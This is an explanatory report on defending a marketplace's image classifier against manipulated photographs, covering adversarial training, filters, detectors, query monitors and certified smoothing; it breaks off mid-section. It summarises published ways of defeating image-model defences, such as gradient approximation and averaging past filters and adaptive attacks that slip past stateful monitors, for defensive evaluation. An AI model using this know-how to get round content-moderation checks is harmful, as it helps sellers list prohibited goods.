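Training with a single attack step takes less compute than training with several, but it can fail completely. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a single-step method produced a CIFAR-10 model with 84.41% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy. This failure, called catastrophic overfitting, occurs when the model learns to withstand only the one-step attack. Another single-step method reached 49.72% robust accuracy, compared with 53.70% for ten-step training.

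*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast training method that avoided collapse only half the time. With an added safeguard, all four runs on CIFAR-10 avoided collapse, and under one strong set of attacks the models scored within 0.1 points of models trained with the slower multi-step method. Four runs are too few to rule out an occasional collapse. A team that uses fast training should therefore test every finished model against many-step PGD attacks before deployment, since clean accuracy does not reveal a collapse.

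Slow training has a milder form of the problem. Robustness on the training pictures keeps improving while robustness on new ones declines. The usual precaution is to test the model on attacked pictures from a separate set after each round of training and keep the version that did best.

### Larger models and generated pictures

Adversarial training needs far more pictures than ordinary training to reach its best results. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so researchers now add millions made by image generators. Bartoldson and colleagues measured how much this helps, and how much larger networks help, by training models with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated pictures. For perfect generated pictures, their fitted formula for the loss is

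$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of pictures, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but $E$ does not. Worse generated pictures raise $E$ and make extra data less useful.

According to the formula, earlier record holders had used networks that were too large for the amount of data. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more pictures with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% robust accuracy, about one point higher than a record holder more than three times its size. The paper's largest model reached 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy after training on 500 million samples.

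Because of $E$, the formula also predicts that robust accuracy on this test will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fast processors then on the market. This is a long extrapolation, since the largest model took a little over $10^{21}$ operations, roughly a billion times fewer.

To find out what causes the limit, three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong. The people classified about 64% of them correctly. Assuming they would also have recognised every picture the model got right, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 pictures invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like something else, as when people took a horse for another animal.

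The agreement between 90.46% and the plateau is suggestive, but the panel was only three colleagues, and the attack targeted the model, not the people. Invalid pictures also explain little of the present shortfall, because with them removed the best model still scored only 79.49%, against an estimated 96.46% for the people. The 90% limit may not apply to the marketplace either. CIFAR-10 pictures are 32 pixels wide, and a change of 8/255 can erase much of what little detail they have. At 224 pixels and 4/255, far fewer knives should become unrecognisable, although Bartoldson and colleagues cite work in which small changes to high-resolution pictures did mislead people.

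### What the leaderboards show

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. An early copy, with entries up to 2020, shows how much adversarial training helps. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary model had 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.00% robust accuracy. The best-known early adversarially trained model, from 2018, reached 44.04% robust accuracy, and the leading model in late 2020 reached 65.87%. The leaderboard restricts the kinds of model that may enter because testing with a fixed attack can make some defences look stronger than they are. The paper *RobustBench* invites outsiders to attack the entries with methods designed for each one.

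Leaderboards of this kind list no ordinary models for comparison apart from a token entry, so they hide what robustness costs. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calculated the cost for all 186 RobustBench models, in percentage points of clean accuracy:

| Test and budget | Models | Most robust model, clean / robust | Average loss against the same architecture | Average loss against the median ordinary model |
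|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 7.59 | 11.41 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 3.50 | 7.11 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 17.47 | 24.34 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 8.52 | 9.48 |

Some of Bunzel's figure captions contradict these numbers, but his text agrees with the tables. The L2 row shows only a small drop in accuracy because the task is easier. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7, more than three times that row's budget of 0.5.

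The ImageNet row is the most relevant to the marketplace, because the pictures are photographs of about the right size. The loss of accuracy depends heavily on which ordinary model is used for comparison. The ten most robust ImageNet models average 77.94% clean accuracy, 4.56 points below the median ordinary model trained without extra data but 13.06 points below the best one. Comparing each model with an ordinary one of the same design isolates the effect of the training, and Bunzel found an exact match for all 30 ImageNet models. But he used the original published weights for the ordinary versions. The improved weights for resnet50 are nearly 5 points more accurate, so a company that already uses them would lose more accuracy than the table suggests.

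On the CIFAR-10 test with the L-infinity budget, the robust model that loses the least accuracy on clean images combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one. Its clean accuracy is 4.27 points below that of the best ordinary model. A company could try the same combination before accepting the larger loss from using a robust classifier alone.

The top of the leaderboard has changed little recently. Bunzel dates its newest entry to 2024. The model he lists first for CIFAR-10 has the same architecture as Bartoldson's model, plus a step after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists Bartoldson's model first, perhaps because it relies on an older copy of the ranking.

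Most teams will not match the leading results. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports 86.65% clean and 50.59% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for its new method on a mid-sized network. A company without hundreds of millions of generated images can probably expect something closer to that. The marketplace could avoid most of the computation by starting from one of the models that RobustBench offers for download. But further training on ordinary photographs would probably erode the model's robustness, so the later training has to be adversarial too.

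### Whether it pays for the marketplace

A simple calculation tells the marketplace when robustness is worth its price. All the figures are illustrative. Suppose adversarial training costs 4.5 points of clean accuracy, about the gap between the ten most robust ImageNet models and the median ordinary one. On a million photographs a day, that means 45,000 extra errors. Suppose also that all 100 manipulated photographs would have got past the ordinary model and that the robust model catches 60 of them. The training then pays only if

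$$\frac{\text{cost of a missed manipulation}}{\text{cost of an ordinary error}} > \frac{45{,}000}{60} = 750$$

If an ordinary error costs 20 cents, mostly in reviewers' time, a missed manipulation must cost at least $150 to justify using the less accurate model. A knife that reaches a child could easily cost the marketplace more than that, but a counterfeit handbag might not. Some of the 45,000 errors will also be prohibited items from careless sellers that the less accurate model misses, and each of these costs as much as a missed manipulation.

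The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| What changes | Extra errors a day | Manipulations caught | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45,000 | 60 | 750 |
| Only 10 of the 100 manipulated photographs use small pixel changes | 45,000 | 6 | 7,500 |
| Clean accuracy falls by 0.5 points | 5,000 | 60 | 83 |
| The robust model screens only 20,000 uploads from new accounts, which include 80 of the manipulated ones | 900 | 48 | 19 |

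7,500 may be the most realistic figure today, since the phishing studies found mostly crude tricks. But telling prohibited from permitted goods is much easier than sorting pictures into 1,000 classes, so the loss of clean accuracy could be well below 4.5 points. The marketplace can measure the loss on its own photographs in a few days. If it is large, using the robust model only for risky uploads is a much better choice than replacing the ordinary model everywhere.

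Attackers' behaviour may also change. If someone sells a tool that automates PGD and the number of manipulated photographs rises from 100 to 10,000 a day, the first ratio falls from 750 to 7.5. A marketplace that decides against adversarial training should therefore count suspected manipulations and repeat the calculation when the number changes.

### What training against one kind of change leaves open

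A model trained at 4/255 learns to resist changes of up to 4/255 to each pixel value. Its robustness usually declines as the changes get larger, and the seller can exceed that limit.

Changing a few pixels completely also falls outside the budget. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacks L-infinity-trained models from RobustBench this way, letting the attack choose 20 to 100 of the 50,176 pixels in an ImageNet picture. On four robust ImageNet models, the new attack succeeded on 90 pictures that an established attack of the same type missed, and the established attack succeeded on 60 that the new one missed. Testing with either attack alone would therefore have overstated the models' robustness.

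Rotating a photograph slightly or shifting its colours changes nearly every pixel value by more than the usual limits on such attacks, but the knife is still as clear as before. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which changing hue and saturation cut ordinary networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. A seller can make such a change with a phone's editing tools.

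Training can generalise only narrowly. In one set of experiments, researchers overlaid half of a network's training pictures with semi-transparent geometric shapes. The network then coped with new arrangements of the shapes but not with new colours. By contrast, six human volunteers recognised more than 93% of the pictures on average, even under the heaviest overlay.

Zimmerli and colleagues also tested 36 models against changes with no size limit, including the overlays, added objects, blur and changes of artistic style. On average, the attacks' success rate fell by 13.4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size, but by only 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training data. The larger models in the sample also tended to have more training data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects. The best model, DINOv2-G, still failed on 10.3% of the pictures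 it had originally classified correctly. None of these attacks searched for a model's particular weaknesses, so the results can't be used to predict how the models would do against PGD.

For a marketplace that faces mostly crude tricks, a larger and better ordinary model may be a better choice than an adversarially trained one. Adding random rotations and colour shifts to its training takes little extra computation. Researchers have also extended adversarial training to search for the worst combination of changes in hue, brightness, contrast and rotation, though each added kind of change makes training slower. Stickers need separate defences, because a small limit on how much each pixel can change does not cover a region whose content the seller chooses freely.

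## Filtering inputs and detecting attacks

Adversarial training changes the model, and the marketplace has to repeat it for every new version. Other defences leave the model unchanged. Software can alter each picture before the model receives it, reject pictures that look manipulated, or detect sellers who repeatedly upload the same picture with small changes. These defences often do well in tests, but mostly against attackers who don't know about them.

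### Simple transformations

A pixel change calculated to mislead a model is a precise pattern, so slightly altering the picture may destroy it. JPEG compression alters a picture by dividing each wave coefficient by a step size and rounding the result to the nearest whole number. If a coefficient is 83 and the step is 20, the result, 4.15, rounds to 4, and the decoder restores 80. If an attacker raises the coefficient to 88, the result still rounds to 4 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 91, the result rounds to 5 and the decoder restores 100, so compression increases the change from 8 to 20.

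Reducing the number of colour levels rounds the pixel values. Blurring averages neighbouring pixels, which cancels fine patterns. Random resizing slightly changes the size of each picture, so the attacker's pattern no longer lines up with the pixel grid it was made for.

The marketplace should recompress pictures after the resize rather than before it. To make a change survive area scaling, a seller shifts whole blocks of 10 by 10 pixels. Shifting an 8 by 8 JPEG block by four brightness levels moves its average coefficient by 32. At quality 60 out of 100, the standard JPEG table rounds that coefficient in steps of 13, so most of the change survives recompression before the resize. After the resize, the same pattern varies from pixel to pixel, and JPEG removes much more of it.

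In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) tested how well black-box attacks, which use only a classifier's scores, survive compression. The attacks altered photographs of cats, changing each pixel value by up to a tenth of the brightness range, until the classifier classified them as dogs. Each attack produced 150 pictures, of which between 1.33% and 18.67%, depending on the attack, lost practically none of their score after JPEG compression.

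This result makes compression look stronger than it is, because the most resistant attack, the researchers' own ECLIPSE, stopped as soon as the score for "dog" passed 0.5, leaving no margin for a drop in score. Compression lowered the score by less than 0.3 for about 89% of ECLIPSE's pictures, so an attacker who kept going until the score reached 0.9 could probably have fooled the classifier far more often.

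### Two standard ways past a filter

Rounding stops an ordinary PGD attack because the gradient of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. A slightly higher coefficient usually rounds to the same number, so the attacker doesn't learn which way to move. The standard workaround, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the image through the real filter but computes the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works for JPEG and blurring because their output closely resembles their input.

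Random filters pose a different problem, since a gradient that is right for one random size may be wrong for the next. The attacker therefore averages the gradient over many random choices, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f(g_r(x)), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(f(g_{r_j}(x)), y)$$

Here $g_r$ is the filter with random choice $r$, and $N$ is the number of choices the attacker tries. The average keeps the direction that does harm under most choices, but computing it takes more computation. An attack on a random audio filter in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) used 20 PGD steps with eight runs each, so it ran the whole defence 160 times per recording.

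Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, measured how much an attacker gains by knowing the filter. They asked a vision-language model to pick a named product from a web page with five product photographs, and changed the pixel values in the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255. People could see such changes but still recognised the products. With JPEG compression at quality 60, the model chose correctly on 40.0% of 60 attacked pages, which fell to 8.3% when the attack accounted for the compression. With added noise as the filter, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1% when the attack accounted for the noise.

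An attacker doesn't need to know the exact JPEG quality the defender uses. In a test with photographs containing text and changes of up to 8/255, JPEG compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9% against attacks built to survive qualities of 60 to 95. One additional attack built for qualities of 10 to 95 lowered accuracy to 57.1%.

Simple transformations take little computing time, but they can reduce accuracy. JPEG compression at quality 60 lowered accuracy on unaltered web pages by 3 percentage points. A loss of that size would give the marketplace 30,000 extra errors a day, so the marketplace should measure the effect on its own photographs before using recompression. If the loss is close to zero, recompression is worth having, though it shouldn't count towards the model's robust accuracy.

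### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and many image generators are diffusion models. *NADD* (2026) describes how such a model can clean an input in two stages. The software first mixes the picture $x$ with random noise $\eta$:

$$x' = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\eta$$

where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. Ideally, the noise drowns the attacker's pattern and the model restores an ordinary photograph of a knife. With too little noise, part of the attack survives. With too much, the model may restore a different object. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) shows both failures for the same purifier at two noise levels.

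The best-known purifier, DiffPure, looked strong when it was new. Its measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has fallen as attacks have improved, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) and Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, report:

| How the attack worked | Robust accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated gradients, in DiffPure's own paper | 70.64% | *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* |
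| Full gradients, averaged over random runs | about 46.84% | *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* |
| Corrected gradients, majority vote of ten purified copies | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Corrected gradients, any of ten copies may fail | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |
| Randomness under the tester's control | 16.8% | *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* |
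| Smooth changes over many pixels, majority vote | 2.73% to 3.13% | Kassis and colleagues |

Part of the fall comes from better gradients. Computing a gradient through every denoising step takes a lot of memory, so earlier teams used shortcuts, and Kassis and colleagues found errors in all the earlier implementations they checked.

The rest comes from how often the tests purified each attacked picture. Most tests purified it once, but a seller can upload it again and get a new random result. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) also stress this risk in *DiffHammer*. If a picture gets through 10% of the time, ten uploads give the seller a 65% chance of success. A majority vote over several purified copies helps, but blocking exact duplicates wouldn't help much, because the seller can change one pixel.

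The last attack in the table defeats even the vote. It smooths each part of the picture differently, which shifts many neighbouring pixels together, and the purifier's noise doesn't hide such broad changes well. The attack limits its changes by a measure of visual similarity rather than a norm, so the result isn't comparable with robust accuracy at 8/255.

Researchers also doubt that purifiers clean pictures as intended. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) attributes most of the protection to randomness, which makes a harmful direction hard to find. Kassis and colleagues argue that an attack with accurate gradients steers the diffusion model itself, because it is a learned network with its own weaknesses. Under their standard attacks on ImageNet at 4/255, robust accuracy with a majority vote was 29.69% to 32.83%. The most robust adversarially trained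 model in Bunzel's comparison has 62.12%.

Papers on new purifiers continue to report much better results. *TARO* (2026) reports 90.10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the smooth attack, which reduced the accuracy of two standard purifiers to zero. The result may be correct, but the test averaged gradients over 20 random runs, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128. An earlier purifier, MimicDiffusion, had a reported accuracy of 92.67%, which Kassis and colleagues lowered to 25.78% under a majority vote by correcting the gradients. It seems wise to wait for an independent attack on TARO.

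Even so, purification can be much better than compression. In the web page test, a fast version of the Divide and Conquer purifier kept accuracy at 87.5% against attackers who didn't know about it and 57.5% against those who did, compared with 8.3% for JPEG. A version with more noise kept 80.8%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered pages by 5.3 points. Lin and colleagues treat the results against informed attackers as upper bounds, because a longer or better attack could lower them.

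Purification also takes far more computation than the model it protects. On pages reduced to 256 by 256 pixels, one run took 0.29 seconds on an H100, a powerful data-centre processor. At that speed, four runs for each of a million photographs would keep 14 H100s busy for about a day. Reducing the images also blurs small text. It lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points, compared with 4.0 points when the purifier processed the full-size picture in overlapping tiles.

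Attacking a purifier also takes a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a weak purifier, which had only nine steps, occupied two A100 processors for two days. A purifier may therefore suit a company that checks a few thousand valuable pictures a day and can't retrain its model. The marketplace would do better to spend the money on adversarial training for risky uploads.

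### Detectors that reject suspicious pictures

A detector checks a picture for signs of manipulation, such as unusual values inside the network or an answer that changes when the software flips or blurs the picture. If it finds any, it rejects the upload or sends it to a reviewer rather than repairing the picture.

Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten such detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. Many of them missed altered pictures even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Panebianco and colleagues found similar gaps in a detector that examines the wave patterns in a picture. Its score is the chance that it ranks a random altered picture as more suspicious than a random original, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.96 for Square Attack, a common method that changes square regions, but 0.50 for ECLIPSE, even though the researchers had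 trained it on ECLIPSE pictures. All the altered pictures showed cats changed to pass as dogs, so the scores may differ for other objects.

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) describes a detector that combines several signals. Its first stage is a network that recognises five kinds of attack. The detector then makes ten altered copies of each picture and measures how much the classifier's answers and internal values vary. A small final network uses these measurements to predict whether the picture was manipulated and to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. Accuracy averaged about 90% on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, and was 89.2% for adversarial patches. The first stage alone wrongly rejected 3.8% of unaltered pictures.

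Boughdiri and colleagues describe their attacker as white-box, but the attacks they list target the classifier, not the detector. They also tested combinations of attacks that AEGIS had not been trained on, and images made with other models. None of these tests used an attack optimised to keep AEGIS's measurements looking normal. An attacker could try this by adding the measurements to the PGD loss and averaging over the random copies. The paper lists adaptive attacks among the remaining risks. The 90% is therefore evidence about attackers who don't know AEGIS is there.

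### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that rejecting a manipulated image is closer in difficulty to classifying it than it seems. A detector handles a photograph $x$ correctly up to distance $\epsilon$ if it gives the right label for $x$ and, for every altered version within that distance, either gives the right label or rejects the image.

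Anyone can turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects. Given a picture $\hat{x}$ that the seller may have altered by up to $\epsilon/2$, the classifier runs the detector and uses its label if there is one. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all pictures within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original $x$ is within that distance. Any accepted picture $x'$ satisfies

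$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \frac{\epsilon}{2} = \epsilon$$

so the detector must label it correctly. A detector that works up to 8/255 therefore yields a classifier that works up to 4/255, with at least the same robust accuracy.

The proof requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The L-infinity and L2 norms meet this requirement, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, its area, does not. The search would also take too much computation for anyone to build the classifier in practice. Tramèr argues that extra computation at this stage has never been known to make classifiers much more robust, and that the real limit seems to be a shortage of training data. If he is right, a spectacular claim about a detector deserves as much doubt as the same claim about a classifier at half the distance.

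Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far better than the best then known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% at an L2 distance of 2.9 implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%. Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks. The marketplace can check a vendor's claims in the same way. If a vendor claims 90% accuracy on ImageNet at 8/255, that implies a classifier with 90% accuracy at 4/255, far above the 62.12% in Bunzel's comparison.

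### Ten thousand alarms a day

Even a detector that performs as advertised can be hard to use, because manipulated photographs are so rare. Suppose it catches 90% of the marketplace's 100 manipulated uploads and wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones. It raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, or about 10,089 a day, and the share that is real is

$$\frac{90}{90 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

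At 30 seconds per alarm, checking them takes 84 hours a day, the work of 11 full-time reviewers. After a hundred false alarms in a row, a reviewer may also start to approve everything. The result depends mostly on the false alarm rate and on which uploads the detector screens:

| Setting | Alarms a day | Real ones | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All uploads, 1% false alarms | 10,089 | 90 | 0.9% |
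| All uploads, 0.1% false alarms | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |
| Only 20,000 uploads from new accounts, with 80 of the manipulated ones; 1% false alarms | 271 | 72 | 27% |
| All uploads, 1% false alarms, but sellers know the detector and it catches only 10% | 10,009 | 10 | 0.1% |

The first row has 111 false alarms for each manipulation caught, well below the 750 extra errors per catch in the adversarial training example. The last row has 1,000. The marketplace should therefore start with new accounts, and treat an alarm as a reason to ask for another photograph or check the account's other listings, not as proof of an attack.

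### Monitoring for near-identical uploads

Attacks that learn from a model's answers typically submit many similar pictures, and *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains how monitors use this similarity to detect them. A monitor stores a compact description of every upload and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to an earlier one. Blacklight, for example, computes a set of short codes, or fingerprints, for each picture. Other monitors track each account separately. One counts how many of an account's pictures fall close to the model's decision threshold, where attackers submit many of their pictures.

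*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) gives the main reason for caution. Researchers attacked Blacklight and three other monitors with methods that adapt to the monitor, and against each monitor at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time. Changing the monitors' settings didn't stop the attacks. The attacks adjust the direction and size of each change so that successive images differ just enough to avoid an alarm. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), researchers also evaded Blacklight with a modified version of an older attack.

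Stricter similarity rules flag more honest users, because legitimate images can also look alike, such as stills from a security camera or a shop's photographs of twenty identical umbrellas. A monitor also can't detect an attack that an attacker prepares offline on a substitute model.

Monitoring is still useful where attempts are limited. A 99% success rate doesn't measure how many uploads the attack needs, and the marketplace's sellers get 50 uploads per account and see only decisions. A monitor that compares pictures across accounts makes it harder to spread an attack over many accounts. It would also catch sellers who repeatedly change the lighting in the same photograph, which is probably more common than an attack designed to avoid Blacklight.

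### What each side can defend

Simple filters can still help because many attackers are careless. A seller who downloads an attack tool may never adapt it to the marketplace's compression, and a filter that spoils the tool's output saves reviewers work. But such filters only help against attackers who calculate pixel changes. A JPEG filter would not have stopped the phishers who recoloured a logo or covered it with a pop-up.

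No filter or detector of this kind guarantees protection against a careful attacker. The marketplace can still use the inexpensive filters while setting its upload limits and review rules as if the filters weren't there. A guarantee would need a proof that covers every change up to a set size. Randomised smoothing, which is related to the noise-and-vote defences, can provide such a proof for small changes.

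## Proving that a prediction cannot change

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated set alters the model's prediction for a given input. The proof doesn't depend on any attack, whereas a model's robust accuracy can fall under a better attack, as happened to DiffPure.

### What a certificate covers

For a model input $x$, a classifier $f$ and a radius $r$, the usual certificate proves that

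$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\|_2 \le r$$

The proof applies to one image, so every uploaded image needs its own. It covers only changes in the stated set, here those with an L2 norm of at most $r$, and it does not show that the prediction is correct.

The marketplace has only the uploaded picture, which the seller may already have altered. The certificate is still useful because distance is the same in both directions. If an upload has a certificate for radius 0.5 and the seller changed the original photograph by less than that, the original is also inside the radius and would have received the same answer. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) sets out this argument for any set of changes. If a picture of a knife is classified as "permitted" with a certificate, either the seller made a change larger than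 the radius or the model would have missed the knife in the original photograph too.

Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate at a given radius. Unlike robust accuracy, it is a lower bound on accuracy against every attack within that radius. A picture without a certificate may still resist every such attack, since the method can fail to find a proof.

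### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, in the form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, replaces the model's single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the picture:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value of the model input. Do this for a small batch of copies, run the model on them and note the class that wins most often.
2. Run the model on a much larger, fresh batch and count the votes for that class.
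3. From the count, calculate a lower bound $p$ on the probability that a noisy copy gets that class. The calculation allows a small chance, such as 0.1%, that the bound is too high.
4. If $p$ is at most one half, abstain. Otherwise the vote cannot change within the L2 radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. This two-class form also works with more classes if all the remaining probability goes to the runner-up.

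The formula follows from the overlap between two clouds of noise. If the seller changes the picture by a distance $r$, the noisy copies of the new picture form a cloud of the same shape, shifted by $r$. Most points that are likely in one cloud are also fairly likely in the other, so the vote can't swing completely. The defender's worst case is a model whose boundary between the classes is flat and at right angles to the shift. Along that direction the noise follows an ordinary bell curve, so the winning class keeps at least this share of the votes:

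$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

The share stays above one half as long as $r$ is smaller than $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. The argument doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so it applies to any classifier, including one that the defender can access only over the internet.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the classifier labels about 930 of 1,000 noisy copies of the knife photograph "prohibited", which gives a lower bound of roughly 0.9. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28, the radius is 0.64. A change of 0.3 could lower the guaranteed share of votes from 90% to 75%, and a change of 0.64 could lower it to 50%.

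A radius of 0.64 is small for a picture of this size. Dividing it by the square root of the number of values gives the largest change that the proof allows at every value at once. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) uses this conversion for the L-infinity norm. For 150,528 values, the result is 0.0017, or 0.42 of a brightness level on a scale of 0 to 255. The certificate does not cover turning a single pixel from black to white, which has an L2 norm of 1.7, or changing every value by 4/255, which has an L2 norm of 6.1.

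### Why more samples barely help

If all $n$ noisy copies get the same answer and the permitted error probability is $\alpha$, the best possible bound is

$$p = \alpha^{1/n}$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.1%, a unanimous vote of 1,000 copies gives a bound of 0.9931 and a radius of about 2.5$\sigma$. A unanimous vote of 100,000 copies raises the bound to 0.99993 but the radius to only about 3.8$\sigma$. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, these radii are 1.2 and 1.9. The marketplace would need more than $10^{34}$ unanimous copies to reach a radius of 6.1.

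More noise also enlarges the radius, but a standard deviation of 0.5 is already half of the full brightness range, and a model can't recognise a knife that the noise has hidden. Ordinary models fail well before the noise hides the object. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) measured smoothing on ImageNet at a standard deviation of 0.5. At radius zero, a model with ordinary training had a certified accuracy of 0.4%, while one trained on noisy pictures reached 56.5%. At radius 1, the noise-trained model's certified accuracy fell to 34.6%.

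Certifying one ImageNet picture with 100,000 copies took 123.5 seconds in these tests. At that speed, certifying a million photographs a day would occupy about 1,400 data-centre processors around the clock. With a 0.1% error probability, the bound could also be too high for as many as 1,000 of those photographs each day.

### Cheaper and stronger versions of smoothing

Lin and colleagues propose a method that avoids most of the sampling. It runs the model once, approximates it by a linear function around the picture, calculates how the noise would spread the logits, and draws votes from a simple distribution fitted to that spread. It takes 10.8 seconds per ImageNet picture and requires no training on noise.

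The new method's results look too good. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma$ at 0.5, a network trained without noise had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero under ordinary smoothing, because its real votes on noisy pictures were mostly wrong. The new method reports 85.4%, also without noise training. The radius formula holds for the real votes, but the method's confidence bound covers votes drawn from the approximation. Lin and colleagues prove that the approximation is close when the noise spreads the logits only a little. The 8.4% result suggests that noise of 0.5 spreads them a lot, so it seems safer to treat the method's output as an estimate than as a certificate.

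Hong and colleagues instead vary the noise from pixel to pixel, with less in the centre of the picture, where the object usually is, and more at the edges. The certified region then extends further in some directions than in others. Suppose the noise is half its usual strength for half of the pixel values and double for the rest. If an attacker changes only the values with weak noise, the guarantee holds only up to half the usual radius. A measure based on the region's volume still gives the full radius, because it uses the geometric mean, and the geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1. Hong and colleagues report both numbers and describe the volume measure as auxiliary, not as a formal guarantee. A buyer of such a system should ask for the smaller radius.

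In the most flexible version by Hong and colleagues, a second network sets the noise for each picture. The proof requires the same noise for the original and the altered picture, so they compute the noise from the original. The marketplace never receives the original of a manipulated photograph, so it would have to compute the noise from the upload, which gives the seller some influence over the noise. The versions with one fixed noise pattern for all pictures don't have this problem.

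A third approach gives an explicitly weaker guarantee to save computation. Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the full certificate with a quick test, which adds noise to the picture once, runs the model, and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold by computing the full certificate for a few hundred unlabelled pictures. On average over many future pictures, the test is guaranteed to approve at most 5% whose prediction an attacker has flipped with a change inside the radius.

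On ImageNet at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing certified 70.06% of pictures, using 2,000 runs of the model per picture. The quick test used 51 runs, 50 of them for the vote, and approved 56.11%, with a measured error of 2.29%. At a radius of 0.5, the quick test approved only 29.01%, compared with 54.65% for smoothing. If the system falls back on the full certificate whenever the quick test rejects a picture, it approves 72.35% at the smaller radius but needs an average of 829 runs per picture.

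Zargarbashi and colleagues list high-throughput content pipelines as a possible use. An average guarantee may be enough for monitoring a pipeline's general robustness, but it protects poorly against the marketplace's sellers. Five percent of a million photographs is 50,000, and all 100 manipulated ones could be among them. The guarantee also assumes that attackers don't control which original pictures arrive, but a seller can photograph the knife in whatever way the test handles worst.

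*Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (Jin, Yi and Huang, 2025) proves an even broader guarantee, a limit on the model's expected error that holds even if an attacker changes every picture, provided each change stays within a certain radius. This limit can guide training towards networks whose layers don't amplify changes much. Because it doesn't cover individual predictions, the marketplace can't use it to decide whether to trust the answer for a particular listing.

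### Networks of limited sensitivity

A network that never amplifies changes can be certified in a single run, without any noise. Suppose the gap between the logits for "prohibited" and "permitted" can change by at most $K$ for each unit of L2 distance. A gap of $g$ then certifies the radius

$$R = \frac{g}{K}$$

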